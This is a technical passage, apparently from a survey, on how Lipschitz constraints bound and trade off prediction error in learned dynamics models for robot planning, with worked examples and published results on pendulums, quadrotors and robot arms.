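Their other theorem covers a slightly altered action $a^*+\Delta$. A solver looks for a state $s^G$ from which the model predicts arrival at the expert's next state. If $s^*$ is the expert's current state, the model's error at the new example is at most

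$$K_A\|\Delta\|+(1+K_S)\,\|s^*-s^G\|+\|\epsilon\|,$$

where $K_A$ and $K_S$ are the constants of the true change in state with respect to action and state, and ϵ is what remains of the solver's error. The model's constant does not appear. The solver has chosen an input where the prediction matches a recorded next state, so the proof needs no limit on how fast the prediction changes between inputs.

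Ke and colleagues checked the bound on a simulated pendulum, where they could compute the true dynamics. They report an average error of 0.02367 against a bound of 0.065. The terms printed for the bound, 12 × 0.0001 + 13 × 0.005, actually add up to 0.0662. These terms have the form of the altered-action theorem, although the text cites the other theorem. An average below the bound only weakly confirms it, because the theorem limits the error of every example, and some errors could exceed the bound without raising the average above it.

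The constant of 12 is hard to reconcile with Ke and colleagues' pendulum equations. It fits the rate of change per second, but the theorem uses the change over one step of 0.02 seconds, for which the constant is about 0.25. With the same distances, the bound would be about 0.006, well below the measured average. The theorem follows from a few lines of algebra, so it is more likely that the printed numbers refer to different scales than that the theorem is wrong. Either way, the check doesn't show how tight the bound is.

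### Estimating the constant of the error itself

The sum $K+L$ covers the worst case, in which the system rises as steeply as it can while the model falls as steeply as it can. A good model changes in the same direction as the system, so its error can change much more slowly. For example, if the system stays wherever it starts, so that $f(s)=s$, and the model is $\hat f(s)=0.01+s$, the sum is 2 but the error is 0.01 everywhere. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (Knuth, Chou et al., 2020) therefore uses $L_e$, the Lipschitz constant of the error function $f-\hat f$, which is never larger than $K+L$ and is zero in this example.

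Their trusted region consists of all states and actions within a distance $r$ of some training input, after they drop the inputs with unusually large errors. Let $b$ be the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest training input, and $e_{\max}$ the largest training error. Then the one-step error anywhere in the region is at most

$$\bar\varepsilon=L_e\,b+e_{\max}.$$

Knuth and colleagues enlarge $r$ until it exceeds $\bar\varepsilon$, and give up if $L_e$ reaches 1. The planner keeps each planned step at least $\bar\varepsilon$ from the region's edge, so the real system also stays inside it.

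The planner also accepts a step only if, according to the model, a controller could return to the plan in a single step from anywhere within $\bar\varepsilon$ of it. This requires at least as many controls as state variables. At each step the controller observes the true state and corrects the previous deviation, leaving only the new one-step error. The real system therefore stays within $\bar\varepsilon$ of the plan, however long the plan is.

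To estimate $L_e$, Knuth and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. They draw a batch of random pairs of inputs from the region, compute the slope of the error between the two inputs in each pair, and keep the largest slope. They repeat this for many batches. As batches grow, the distribution of these maxima approaches one of three standard forms, and only the reverse Weibull form has a finite upper end. They fit that form, take its upper end as the estimate of $L_e$, and check the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They then add a safety margin, which is 1.96 standard errors for 97.5% confidence.

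The method estimates three constants in this way, one for the error and two for parts of the learned model, so the overall confidence is $0.975^3$, or about 93%. This confidence applies to the whole plan rather than to each step. However, it is exact only in the limit of infinitely large batches, and passing the test does not prove that the fitted form is right. Suppose the error is steep only in a patch that fills 0.1% of the region. One of the experiments used 275 samples, which would all miss such a patch 76% of the time, and the fit would then not detect it.

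Knuth and colleagues tested the method on a simple two-dimensional system, a simulated quadrotor with six controls, and a simulated robot arm with seven joints. The table compares the guaranteed limit with the largest distance from the plan in any run. The plain planner skipped the checks on the region and the controller, and had access to more training data.

| System | State and control dimensions | Training points | Guaranteed limit | Trusted region | Plain planner |
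|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 4 | 9,000 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 9 million | 0.134 | 0.008 | 153 |
| Robot arm | 14 | 2,475 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 1.27 |

The guarantee held in every run, by a wide margin for the quadrotor. In a separate test, the arm moved around a table in 20 runs without a collision, and its largest deviation was 0.107, close to the limit of 0.111.

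*Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) extends the method to systems with fewer controls than state variables, such as cars. At each point, it uses the smallest error bound that any recording gives, instead of using one limit for the whole region. This steers the planner towards places where the model is accurate. Training also penalises the steepest slope of the model's error in each batch of data, to keep that slope small.

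Chou and colleagues tested their method in 125 trials with a car, a quadrotor and a rope, and no trial exceeded the method's limit on distance from the plan. When they replaced the Lipschitz bound with the average training error, the limits failed in 6 of 50 car trials, 14 of 65 quadrotor trials and all 10 rope trials. With the largest training error instead, the limits held for the car, but 19 car trials had no feasible plan. No quadrotor trial had a feasible plan, and the limits failed in 6 rope trials. The Lipschitz bound also depends on staying in the region where they estimated the constant. When the planner could leave that region, the limits failed in 43 car trials, 65 quadrotor trials and 9 rope trials.

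### Noise in the recordings

The bound so far assumes that each recorded next state is exact. If a recorded state can be off by up to $c$, the model's true error at a recorded input may exceed the measured error by up to $c$, and the nearest-recording bound becomes $\varepsilon+c+(K+L)r$. Wei and colleagues state the bound in this form.

Noise causes much larger errors in estimates of the constant. Noise of at most $c$ in each output can add up to $2c/d$ to the slope measured between two recordings whose inputs are a distance $d$ apart. With $c=0.01$ and $d=0.001$, that is 20, many times the pendulum's true constant. If $c$ is known, subtracting $2c$ from the distance between the outputs before dividing by $d$ restores a lower bound on the constant. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses the triangle inequality in this way for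 bounded noise in both inputs and outputs.

In *Statistical Safety and Robustness Guarantees for Feedback Motion Planning*, Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2022) mainly criticize the two earlier methods for how they handle noise. They applied the earlier estimation procedure to a simulated quadrotor with added noise, a real quadrotor and a real wheeled robot. In all three cases the fitted distribution had no upper limit, which implies an infinite Lipschitz constant and therefore an infinite error bound.

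The replacement method relies on the size of the error, which stays finite if the noise is bounded, rather than on its slope. A second network learns an upper limit on the error at each state and action. The method then uses extreme value theory to estimate how far the actual error can exceed that limit, and adds this amount as a margin. It still uses a Lipschitz constant, but for a noise-free quantity computed from learned networks.

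The real system stayed within the predicted distance of the plan in all runs. The wheeled robot completed 24 runs among barrels without a collision. A planner that checked only the planned path, with no allowance for error, hit barrels in 40% of its runs.

### How much data full coverage takes

The nearest-recording bound also gives the number of recordings needed to guarantee a given accuracy everywhere. Suppose the model fits every recording exactly and $K+L=2.4$ in the maximum norm, which measures distance by the largest difference in any single coordinate. To guarantee an error of at most 0.1, every input must lie within 0.1/2.4 = 1/24 of a recording. Each recording then covers a cube with sides of 1/12, so a cube with sides of 1 needs 12 recordings along each axis.

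At 12 recordings per axis, four dimensions require $12^4$ = 20,736 recordings, which is practical for a simulator, but twelve dimensions require about $9\times10^{12}$. No other arrangement needs fewer, because each recording covers only $1/12^d$ of the volume in $d$ dimensions. A training error of 0.02 uses up part of the tolerance and raises the count to 15 per axis, or $1.3\times10^{14}$ recordings in twelve dimensions. A small greyscale image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 dimensions, so a guarantee over all possible images is infeasible.

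Lowering the model constant $L$ greatly reduces the data needed when $L$ is much larger than $K$. If a steep network raises $K + L$ to 24, for example, the four-dimensional cube needs 10,000 times as many recordings. But the reduction is limited because $K + L$ can never fall below $K$.

The Lipschitz constant of the error function can be much smaller. Knuth and colleagues' quadrotor has twelve dimensions of state and control, so its 9 million training points amount to fewer than four per axis. The guarantee could still be useful because the estimated constant of the error function was only about 0.2. With a constant of 0.2 in the maximum norm, one exact measurement of the error at the centre of the unit cube would determine the error throughout the cube to within 0.1. The difficulty is establishing that the constant is this small, which again takes samples from the whole region.

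Real data rarely fill the whole space. A robot's joints move together, and its controller ties each action to the state, so recordings often lie near a set of much lower dimension. At the same tolerance, a path of length 1 needs only about 12 recordings, whatever the dimension of the space around it, and a smooth surface of dimension $m$ needs roughly $12^m$ per unit of its $m$-dimensional volume. The 2,475 points for the fourteen-dimensional arm all lay on or near an expert's trajectories, which helps explain how so few could suffice. For the rope, which has 24 dimensions of state and control, Chou and colleagues covered the part they needed with 41,000 points around three demonstrations.

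The guarantee then holds only near that set. With $K+L=2.4$, moving 0.02 away from it adds 0.048 to the bound, almost half the tolerance. A planner therefore needs a trusted region wide enough to move in, and Chou and colleagues describe the trade-off in choosing its radius. If the radius is too small, the region breaks into separate pieces and the planner cannot cross between them. If it is too large, the region includes places where the model is poor, and the possible deviation from the plan may grow until it no longer fits inside the region.

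## What the constraint costs in fit, and how to set it

A lower Lipschitz constant tightens the bounds on rollout error and on error away from the data only if the one-step error stays the same. Once the limit on the model's constant falls below the real system's constant, the one-step error has to rise, regardless of network size or the amount of data.

### The smallest possible error

Take two inputs $x$ and $y$ a distance $d$ apart, and suppose the system's outputs there differ by $Kd$. Let the model's constant be $L<K$. The triangle inequality, applied by way of the two predictions, gives

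$$Kd=\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le\|f(x)-\hat f(x)\|+\|\hat f(x)-\hat f(y)\|+\|\hat f(y)-f(y)\| .$$

The middle distance on the right is at most $Ld$, so the two errors add up to at least $(K-L)d$. The larger of them is therefore at least

$$\frac{(K-L)\,d}{2}.$$

For a model with a single output, the smallest possible maximum error in fitting $f$ under a Lipschitz bound $L$ is $E$, the largest value of $\tfrac12\big(|f(x)-f(y)|-L\|x-y\|\big)$ over all pairs of inputs. The function $\hat f(x)=E+\min_y\big(f(y)+L\|x-y\|\big)$ achieves this error and has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$. Setting $y=x$ shows that it never exceeds $f(x)+E$, and the definition of $E$ shows that it never falls below $f(x)-E$. A real network may have a larger error, partly because some activation functions prevent it from using all the slope that the bound allows.

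The error forced by the constraint depends on the distance between states as well as on how steeply the dynamics change between them. Suppose two pendulums lean 90 degrees from upright on opposite sides, and both are falling at 5 radians per second. Their states are 10.48 apart and their next states are 12.09 apart, a ratio of only 1.15. A model with a Lipschitz constant of 1 must have an error of at least 0.80 at one of the two states. For comparison, full torque changes the angular velocity by 0.3 per step. A much steeper change over a short distance forces a smaller error. If the true ratio $K$ exceeds the model's constant $L$ by 10 over a distance of 0.01, the unavoidable error is 0.05.

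### When a lower constant makes rollouts worse

Suppose the state is a single number between −1 and 1, and the true dynamics are $s'=1.2s$. The true next states from −1 and 1 are 2.4 apart, but a model with a slope of at most 1 predicts next states at most 2 apart, so its error is at least 0.2 at one of them. The model $\hat f(s)=s$ achieves this minimum. A model with a slope of 1.25 has an error of 0.05 at both ends. The rollouts from 0.1 are as follows.

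| | Largest one-step error | State after 10 steps | Rollout error |
|---|---|---|---|
| True system | | 0.62 | |
| Model with slope 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Model with slope 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

The constrained model is worse, even though it doesn't amplify errors. It predicts that the state never changes, so a planner that uses it wouldn't counteract the drift away from zero.

The multi-step bound can rank these two models in the wrong order. With each model's own constant, it favours the constrained model from 12 steps onwards, by 2.4 to 2.7, but the actual errors at 12 steps are 0.79 for the constrained model and 0.56 for the steeper one. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) point out in *On Training in Imagination* that lowering the constants helps their bound on total reward only if it outweighs any increase in one-step error. Across their 525 simulated configurations,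 the median actual error was 1.5% of that bound, although in a few the two were almost equal. A designer therefore cannot choose $L$ reliably by minimising the bound.

The slope also has to be right, not just small. Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, study models that predict a rate of change $\hat F$ and take each step by adding the rate times the time step $\Delta t$. Let $F$ be the true rate and $\varepsilon=F-\hat F$ the error in the rate. If the system and the model both take two such steps from the same state, the difference between them is approximately

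$$2\Delta t\,\varepsilon+\Delta t^2\big[(J_F-J_{\hat F})\,F+J_{\hat F}\,\varepsilon\big].$$

The last term, the amplification of the first step's error, shrinks as the model's Jacobian $J_{\hat F}$ shrinks. But if the system is steep, shrinking $J_{\hat F}$ also increases the mismatch $J_F-J_{\hat F}$ in the term before it.

For some systems, a model with a low Lipschitz constant is never accurate. In a chaotic system, small differences grow on average by a factor of $e^{\lambda\Delta t}$ per step, where $\lambda > 0$ is the leading Lyapunov exponent. *Small Models, Strong Priors* (2026), which presents compact networks for simulating physical fields, states that an accurate model's constant must be at least this factor. Janvier and Meunier likewise object that a constant below 1 suits systems that settle to a steady state, which chaotic systems never do. The pendulum isn't chaotic without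 a changing torque, but it has the same difficulty near upright, where one kind of difference grows by a factor of 1.21 per step in any units.

### When the constraint helps

The same inequality helps when the steepness comes from noise. Suppose the system is again $s'=1.2s$, but there are only four recordings, two of them slightly wrong.

| State | True next state | Recorded next state |
|---|---|---|
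| −1 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

A flexible model can fit all four recordings exactly, for example by joining them with straight lines. That model's one-step error is never more than 0.04, but its slope between 0 and 0.1 is 2. Starting from 0.03, its rollout goes to 0.02, then 0, then −0.04, and reaches −0.57 after ten steps. The true state moves in the opposite direction, to 0.19.

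Fitting the recordings by least squares with the slope limited to 1.2 recovers the true line. The recorded outputs at 0 and 0.1 differ by 0.2, so the constraint forces a misfit of at least $(2-1.2)\times0.1/2=0.04$, which is exactly the noise. Even a limit of 1 gives a better rollout than the exact fit. The resulting model, $s+0.005$, has a one-step error of up to 0.205, but its rollout from 0.03 ends at 0.08. With random noise, the fit would not match the true line so closely, because some errors would make the data look flatter rather than steeper.

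A Lipschitz bound raises training error whether it keeps the model from fitting noise or from fitting real dynamics, so the two cases cannot be distinguished by training error alone.

### Experiments on the trade-off

Asadi and colleagues tested the constraint on two control tasks, using 15,000 transitions from Cart Pole, where a cart balances a pole, and 10,000 from Pendulum. On Cart Pole, they trained 20 networks for each of several limits $k$ and kept the one with the median cross-validation error, so that a lucky fit would not skew the result. They then trained a controller on long rollouts in the chosen model, using the task's actual reward, and tested it in the real environment. They repeated the experiment on Pendulum with a different learning algorithm. On both tasks, an intermediate $k$ gave the highest reward.

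The experiments' graphs label $k$ as the Lipschitz constant, but in training $k$ limited the size of the weights. These values can differ greatly. For example, a 64-by-64 matrix whose entries all equal 0.1 has a spectral norm of 6.4. The layers' norms also multiply to give the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so halving $k$ in a network with three weight matrices reduces that bound by a factor of eight. The experiments therefore support a moderate constraint, but they do not show which Lipschitz constant was best.

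Asadi and colleagues also ran a supervised test with five known functions: $\tanh x+3$, $x^2$, $\sin x-5$, $\sin x-3$ and $\sin^2x$. The main text describes 30 points in total, while the appendix describes 30 per function, with inputs drawn at random between −2 and 2. Five networks had to fit the points without being given labels for which function produced each one. Training alternated between estimating which network each point belonged to and refitting the networks. The final loss, measured by Wasserstein distance, was lowest at intermediate values of $k$.

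The lower bound on fit error explains the rise at small $k$. Between 0.5 and 2, $x^2$ increases by 3.75, but the output of a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can change by at most 1.5, so its error is at least 1.125 at one of the two points. The rise at large $k$ probably occurs because, with few points and no labels, a steep network can pass through points that belong to different functions.

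Wei and colleagues limited the Lipschitz constant itself in networks that predict a system's rate of change. For a linear system with a constant of 2.01, both training and test error rose when the limit was far below 2.01. They recommend a limit at least comparable to the system's constant. For an oscillator and a robot arm, they used limits of 4.02 and 2.55, which are 2.4 and 4.3 times their estimates of the systems' constants. With these limits, the constraint had almost no effect on one-step fit. On the linear system with a quarter of the data, the constrained networks had a mean squared test error of 0.00544, compared with 0.00547 for ordinary networks. The constrained networks still produced more accurate simulated trajectories on all three systems. This is good evidence that a limit at or above the system's constant can improve simulated trajectories without worsening one-step fit.

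A test on a real drone shows that the best limit can depend on conditions. *Neural-ESO* (Zhang, Suganda and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to predict the disturbance on a landing drone, which comes mainly from air pushed back by the ground. A conventional estimator then corrected the network's remaining errors in flight. The table gives the mean height error in centimetres, with the standard deviation, in the training conditions and beside a sloping surface absent from training.

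| Limit on the constant | Training conditions | Beside the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.73 ± 2.42 | 1.69 ± 2.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 ± 0.11 | 0.63 ± 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 ± 0.12 | 1.53 ± 2.07 |
| 2.0 | 1.43 ± 2.11 | 2.59 ± 2.49 |
| No network | 1.84 ± 1.89 | 0.66 ± 0.10 |

The best limit was 1.0 in the training conditions and 0.5 beside the slope. Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result at 0.2 to underfitting, and the one at 2.0 to sensitivity to noise and poor extrapolation. The large standard deviations make some differences uncertain. Beside the slope, the best network reduced the estimator's own error only slightly, from 0.66 to 0.63 centimetres. The network predicts only a correction to known equations of motion, so these numbers do not apply to models that predict the whole next state.

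In latent world models, the best Lipschitz constant also depends on which prediction error is measured. The linear part of *Koopman Dreamer* rotates pairs of latent variables and multiplies each pair by a learned factor, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest factor. Its developers trained six versions for drone navigation, with constants from 0.849 to 1.026, and compared their predictions 64 steps ahead. The smallest constant gave the lowest error for the latent state, but not for any of the predicted observations. A constant of 0.881 was best for velocity and distance-sensor readings, and 0.943 was best for reward and position relative to the goal. Raising the constant from 0.943 to 1.026 increased the mean squared latent error from 0.05 to 2.27.

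A likely reason is that strong contraction erases information. After 64 steps, a factor of 0.849 leaves about 0.003% of an initial difference, while 0.943 leaves 2.3%. Two latent states can then be close because the model has lost what distinguished them. The error bars in this experiment show variation across test batches, not across training runs, so the exact best values are uncertain.

Lower growth does not always improve planning. Bhand and Joshi also used their pendulum models to choose actions, with a planner that compared 32 random sequences of ten actions. The average total reward was −713 without the training term that reduces growth, −756 with it, and −768 with a stronger version. Reward without the term varied by 62 between training runs, so the evidence of harm is weak, but there is no sign of a benefit. Bhand and Joshi suggest that their result differs from Asadi and colleagues'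 because their planner searches a fixed model, whereas Asadi and colleagues trained a controller inside the model.

### Impacts, contacts and shocks

Some dynamics have no finite Lipschitz constant. Suppose a ball moves towards a wall at 5 metres per second, and the time step is 0.01 seconds. If it starts 0.049 metres from the wall, it hits the wall within the step and bounces back at, say, 4 metres per second. If it starts 0.051 metres away, it is still moving towards the wall at 5 metres per second when the step ends. A difference of 2 millimetres in starting position becomes a difference of 9 metres per second in velocity, and the ratio grows without limit as the two starting points approach the 0.05-metre threshold from either side.

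Any model with a finite constant must therefore have an error close to 4.5 metres per second somewhere near the threshold. The constant determines how far the error spreads. With a constant of 100, the predicted velocity can change by 9 metres per second only across a strip at least 9 centimetres wide, and with a constant of 1,000 the minimum width is 9 millimetres. Halfway across the strip, the model predicts that the ball moves towards the wall at 0.5 metres per second, which no ball does after such a step. The average error can still be small if few recordings fall in the strip.

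Lakshmanan and Chopra (2026), in *Hybrid Neural World Models*, accept that the network will be wrong at such events and try to detect when. They studied chemical reaction fronts, shock waves in a gas, and a ball bouncing inside a cube. Their network $\hat f(s,T)$ predicts the state a time $T$ ahead in one pass, for several values of $T$. To check a prediction, they compare it with two successive predictions over half the time:

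$$\hat e(s,T)=\big\|\hat f(s,T)-\hat f\big(\hat f(s,T/2),\,T/2\big)\big\| .$$

The true system reaches the same state whether it advances by $T$ once or by $T/2$ twice. If the network's error is at most $\varepsilon$ for both time spans, and the true dynamics over $T/2$ have Lipschitz constant $L$, its two predictions differ by at most $\varepsilon(2+L)$. The single long prediction contributes up to $\varepsilon$. The first half-prediction contributes up to $L\varepsilon$, because the true dynamics can multiply its error by up to $L$, and the second contributes up to another $\varepsilon$. At a shock or a collision, $L$ is infinite, so the bound does not limit the disagreement.

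A large disagreement is therefore a warning, but a small one does not prove that the prediction is right. For example, a network that returns its input unchanged always has zero disagreement, and Lakshmanan and Chopra's networks learned to do this when trained only to minimise the disagreement. The check is useful only because the main training compares predictions with true future states.

They measured how well the disagreement separates the quarter of trajectories with the largest errors from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median score was 0.76 over 54 combinations of system, time span and test set. The score was below chance only once, at 0.44, for balls with unfamiliar gravity and bounciness, where the network's errors came mostly from miscounting collisions.

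Handing the quarter of trajectories with the largest disagreement to a conventional physics solver reduced the average error by 43% to 52%, whereas a random quarter would reduce it by about 25%. The combined system was still about three times faster than the solver alone. However, designers of learned models often lack such a solver. A planner could instead use the disagreement to avoid doubtful actions, but Lakshmanan and Chopra did not test this. A Lipschitz limit can still be useful for the smooth motion between impacts if the designer estimates the constant there and leaves the impacts out.

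### Scaling the data and estimating the system's constant

Because the Lipschitz constant depends on the units of the data, the designer should scale the data before choosing a limit. Dividing each state variable by its standard deviation is a reasonable default. If the designer knows how much error the task tolerates in each variable, dividing by those tolerances is better, because scaled errors of the same size then matter equally to the task.

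The limit on the network has to account for this scaling. In Wei and colleagues' networks, a fixed matrix $A_F$ scales the inputs and a factor $\gamma'$ scales the outputs, so the overall Lipschitz constant is at most $\gamma'\|A_F\|_2$. If the inputs have a standard deviation of 0.5, scaling doubles them, so $\gamma'$ has to be half the intended limit. Residual models often scale states and changes separately. If states have a standard deviation of 2 and changes have a standard deviation of 0.5, a network constant of 1 in scaled units is 0.25 in the original units. The model adds the network's output to the current state, so its overall constant is at most 1.25.

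The units of the actions also matter if the limit covers them. The pendulum's Lipschitz constant with respect to the action is 0.15 when torque is measured in newton metres, but 3 when it is measured in units of 20 newton metres. With the larger unit, an overall limit of 1.5 would halve the predicted effect of the motor.

The next step is to estimate the system's constant in the chosen units by taking pairs of recordings with nearly equal actions and dividing the distance between their next states by the distance between their current states. Noise inflates this ratio most for the closest pairs. The table shows the effect for the pendulum near upright, in the direction in which distances grow most, if each recorded next state can be off by 0.01.

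| Distance between current states | Ratio without noise | Largest ratio with noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.48 | 3.48 |
| 0.1 | 1.48 | 1.68 |
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.48 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.43 |

Plotting the largest ratio against distance therefore helps separate the system from the noise. A ratio that keeps rising as the pairs get closer, roughly in proportion to one over the distance, points to noise or a jump in the dynamics, which repeated recordings from the same state can distinguish. A level stretch at moderate distances gives a usable estimate of the Lipschitz constant, here about 1.48. At large distances the ratio falls because it averages over steep and flat parts of the dynamics.

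Models that predict a rate of change have a second problem with noise, because the designer usually has to calculate the rate from successive states. Janvier and Meunier warn that this amplifies noise more as the time step shrinks. Wei and colleagues, for example, use a linear system with 100 readings per second and measurement noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Dividing the difference between successive readings by the time step gives noise of about 1.4 in the rate, while the true rate is at most about 8.5. Wei and colleagues therefore smoothed the trajectories before computing rates. Janvier and Meunier instead fit a smooth curve to the trajectory, which avoids the amplification but makes the rates less accurate.

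### Allowing for the time step

A constant close to 1 can still allow a lot of growth. Over 100 steps, a constant of 1.02 per step allows differences to grow 7.2-fold, and 1.05 allows 130-fold growth. Because the constant compounds with each step, a limit chosen for one time step is wrong for another. Halving the pendulum's time step lowers its constant from 1.478 to 1.220, but the product over two half-steps is still about 1.49. Keeping the limit at 1.478 for the shorter step would allow more than twofold growth over the same 0.05 seconds.

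If a model predicts a rate of change with Lipschitz constant $\ell$, its prediction over a time $\Delta t$ has a constant of at most $e^{\ell\Delta t}$. This bound can greatly overestimate how much the difference between two states grows. The linear system that Wei and colleagues used has $\ell=2.01$ per second, so the bound allows growth by a factor of 1.02 per reading and 7.5 per second, but every difference between two states actually shrinks by 18% per second. The system mostly rotates, and rotation makes the rate depend strongly on the state without moving two states apart. A good fit here requires a limit on $\ell$ of at least 2.01, but such a limit does not ensure stable rollouts.

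### Comparing several limits

The estimate gives a starting point for a sweep, in which the designer compares models trained with limits from somewhat below the estimate to several times above it, plus one with no limit. For long rollouts, it makes sense to space the limits by the growth they allow. Over 100 steps, growth factors of 1, 3, 10 and 30 correspond to limits of 1, 1.011, 1.023 and 1.035 per step. Each limit needs several training runs, because two runs with the same limit can differ by more than the effect of changing the limit.

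One-step error on held-out data shows where the limit starts to remove real dynamics. If training and test errors both rise as the limit falls, the model is probably underfitting. A low one-step error does not guarantee accurate long predictions. *SJEPA* (2026), which combines explicit formulas with neural networks in a latent model, recommends assessing long predictions separately.

The designer should therefore also compare rollout errors, starting from many states and applying the recorded actions. The rollouts should be as long as the planner's. They should come from trajectories held out whole, because splitting a trajectory puts almost identical neighbouring states in both the training and test sets. For latent models, the designer should compare errors in predicted observations and rewards, because the *Koopman Dreamer* results show that latent error can favour a model that has lost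 information.

A trivial model that predicts no change is also a useful baseline. In the $s'=1.2s$ example, this is the model with slope 1. If the rollouts start at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the slope-1 model has an error of 0.21 at 17 steps, compared with 0.22 for the model with slope 1.25, even though it predicts no motion. A limit that reduces error only at long horizons, and does no better than this trivial model, has not improved the dynamics.

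If two limits give similar rollout errors, the one with the lower one-step error is the safer choice for a planner that replans at every step. The final comparison should be of task performance, since better predictions do not always lead to better control. *Koopman Dreamer* likewise recommends tuning the range using both predicted observations and task performance. If the robot will work in conditions outside the training data, the test should include some of them, because the drone's best limit in familiar conditions was twice its best limit beside the slope.

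## Building the bound into the network's weights

Restricting a network's weight matrices during training guarantees that it stays within a chosen Lipschitz limit for every input, because the weights alone determine an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The guarantee also covers states missing from the recorded data, which matters because a rollout can drift into them.

### The product of layer norms

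A feedforward network alternates weight matrices with a simple activation function σ, such as ReLU:

$$f(x)=W_n\,\sigma\big(W_{n-1}\cdots\sigma(W_1x+b_1)\cdots+b_{n-1}\big)+b_n .$$

Multiplying by a matrix $W$ enlarges a difference by a factor of at most $\|W\|_2$. The biases cancel from the difference between two outputs, and ReLU and tanh both have constant 1. The composition rule then gives

$$L(f)\le\|W_1\|_2\,\|W_2\|_2\cdots\|W_n\|_2 .$$

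To keep the network's Lipschitz constant within $c$, the designer can limit the constant of each of the $n$ matrices to $c^{1/n}$, which is 1.145 for $c=1.5$ and three matrices. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes layers with constant 1 as by far the most common choice. Multiplying the output of a network built from such layers by $c$ gives a limit of $c$. The paper also notes that standard attention layers need not have a finite constant, so this method does not carry over directly to transformer world models.

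Asadi and colleagues list the Frobenius norm as a matrix's Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance, but this norm can overestimate the constant, and the overestimates multiply across layers. For three layers that each apply a 64-by-64 rotation, the bound would be 512 instead of 1.

### Clipping, projection and spectral normalisation

Many of these methods come from work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. A variant called the Wasserstein GAN needs a discriminator with a limited Lipschitz constant, so its training procedure clips the weights, moving any weight outside the range from $-k$ to $k$ to the nearest end of that range. *MaxGain* (2018) points out that clipping keeps the Lipschitz constant finite but leaves its value unknown.

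Clipping the weights bounds a matrix's spectral norm, but it also rules out many matrices that would satisfy the bound. A 64-by-64 matrix with entries of at most $k$ in absolute value has a spectral norm of at most $64k$, so guaranteeing a norm of at most 1 requires $k=1/64$. Under this clip, a matrix can reach a norm of 1 only if it responds to a single input direction and maps the other 63 to zero. If it stretches all directions equally, it can stretch them by a factor of at most 1/8. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, criticise clipping because it pushes the network to rely on a few features. This is a serious drawback for a dynamics model of a robot with many joints, which needs to use many features.

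Projection limits the spectral norm itself. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, treat training as a constrained optimisation problem. After each gradient update, the training program replaces every weight matrix by

$$\frac{W}{\max(1,\ \|W\|_2/c)} ,$$

where $c$ is now the limit for that layer. A matrix within the limit stays as it is, and a larger one shrinks until its norm is exactly $c$. The whole matrix shrinks, not only the direction that broke the limit. With $c=1$, a matrix with singular values 2 and 1 ends up with 1 and 0.5.

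Spectral normalisation stores an unrestricted matrix $W$ for each layer but makes every prediction with $W/\|W\|_2$, and training differentiates through the division. Miyato and colleagues' version also scales up matrices whose norm is below 1, so every layer has a norm of exactly 1.

Both methods need the spectral norm at every update, and a full singular value decomposition each time would be slow for a large network. Miyato and colleagues estimate it by power iteration. The program keeps a vector $u$ for each matrix, initially random, and repeats these steps:

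1. Compute $W^{\mathsf T}u$ and scale it to length 1. Call the result $v$.
2. Compute $Wv$ and scale it to length 1. This is the new $u$.
3. Take $u^{\mathsf T}Wv$ as the estimate of the spectral norm.

For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values 6.708 and 2.236. Starting from $u=(1,0)$, the estimates are 5, then 6.672, then 6.708. Each round multiplies the part of the vector along each singular direction by the square of its singular value, here 45 and 5, so the second part shrinks by a factor of nine relative to the first.

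One round per update is usually enough because the weights change only slightly between updates and the program can start from the previous $u$. But the estimate is never above the true norm, so dividing by it can leave a layer slightly over its limit. Miyato and colleagues found that most layers stayed within 0.05 of the target, though two were off by more than 0.1 early in training. If all three layers of a network are 5% over, the network's bound is 1.74 instead of the intended 1.5. After training, the designer should therefore compute the exact norms and rescale the weights if necessary. For convolutional layers, Miyato and colleagues flatten the filter into a matrix, whose norm differs from the layer's true norm by a factor that depends on stride and padding.

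### Neural Lander

In *Neural Lander*, Shi, Shi and colleagues (2018) used spectral normalisation to land a quadrotor. Their ReLU network has four hidden layers and predicts the aerodynamic force from the drone's height, velocity, orientation and rotor commands. The dynamics model adds this force to known equations of motion, so the network doesn't have to predict the whole next state. To keep the network's Lipschitz constant at or below $\gamma$, they scale each of its five weight matrices to a spectral norm of $\gamma^{1/5}$.

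The controller needs this limit because it faces a circular problem. It chooses rotor commands that cancel the predicted force, but that force depends on the commands. The controller therefore evaluates the network at the previous commands, computes new ones, and repeats this at the next time step. With the state held fixed, the commands converge to a unique solution if

$$\|B_0^{-1}\|_2\,L_a<1,$$

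where $B_0^{-1}$ converts desired forces and torques into commands and $L_a$ is the network's Lipschitz constant. Under this condition the update is a contraction. Shi and colleagues also prove that the drone's position error shrinks to a fixed range, whose size grows with the largest prediction error and with $L_a$. The proof assumes that the prediction error has a known upper limit, which the constraint on the weights does not supply.

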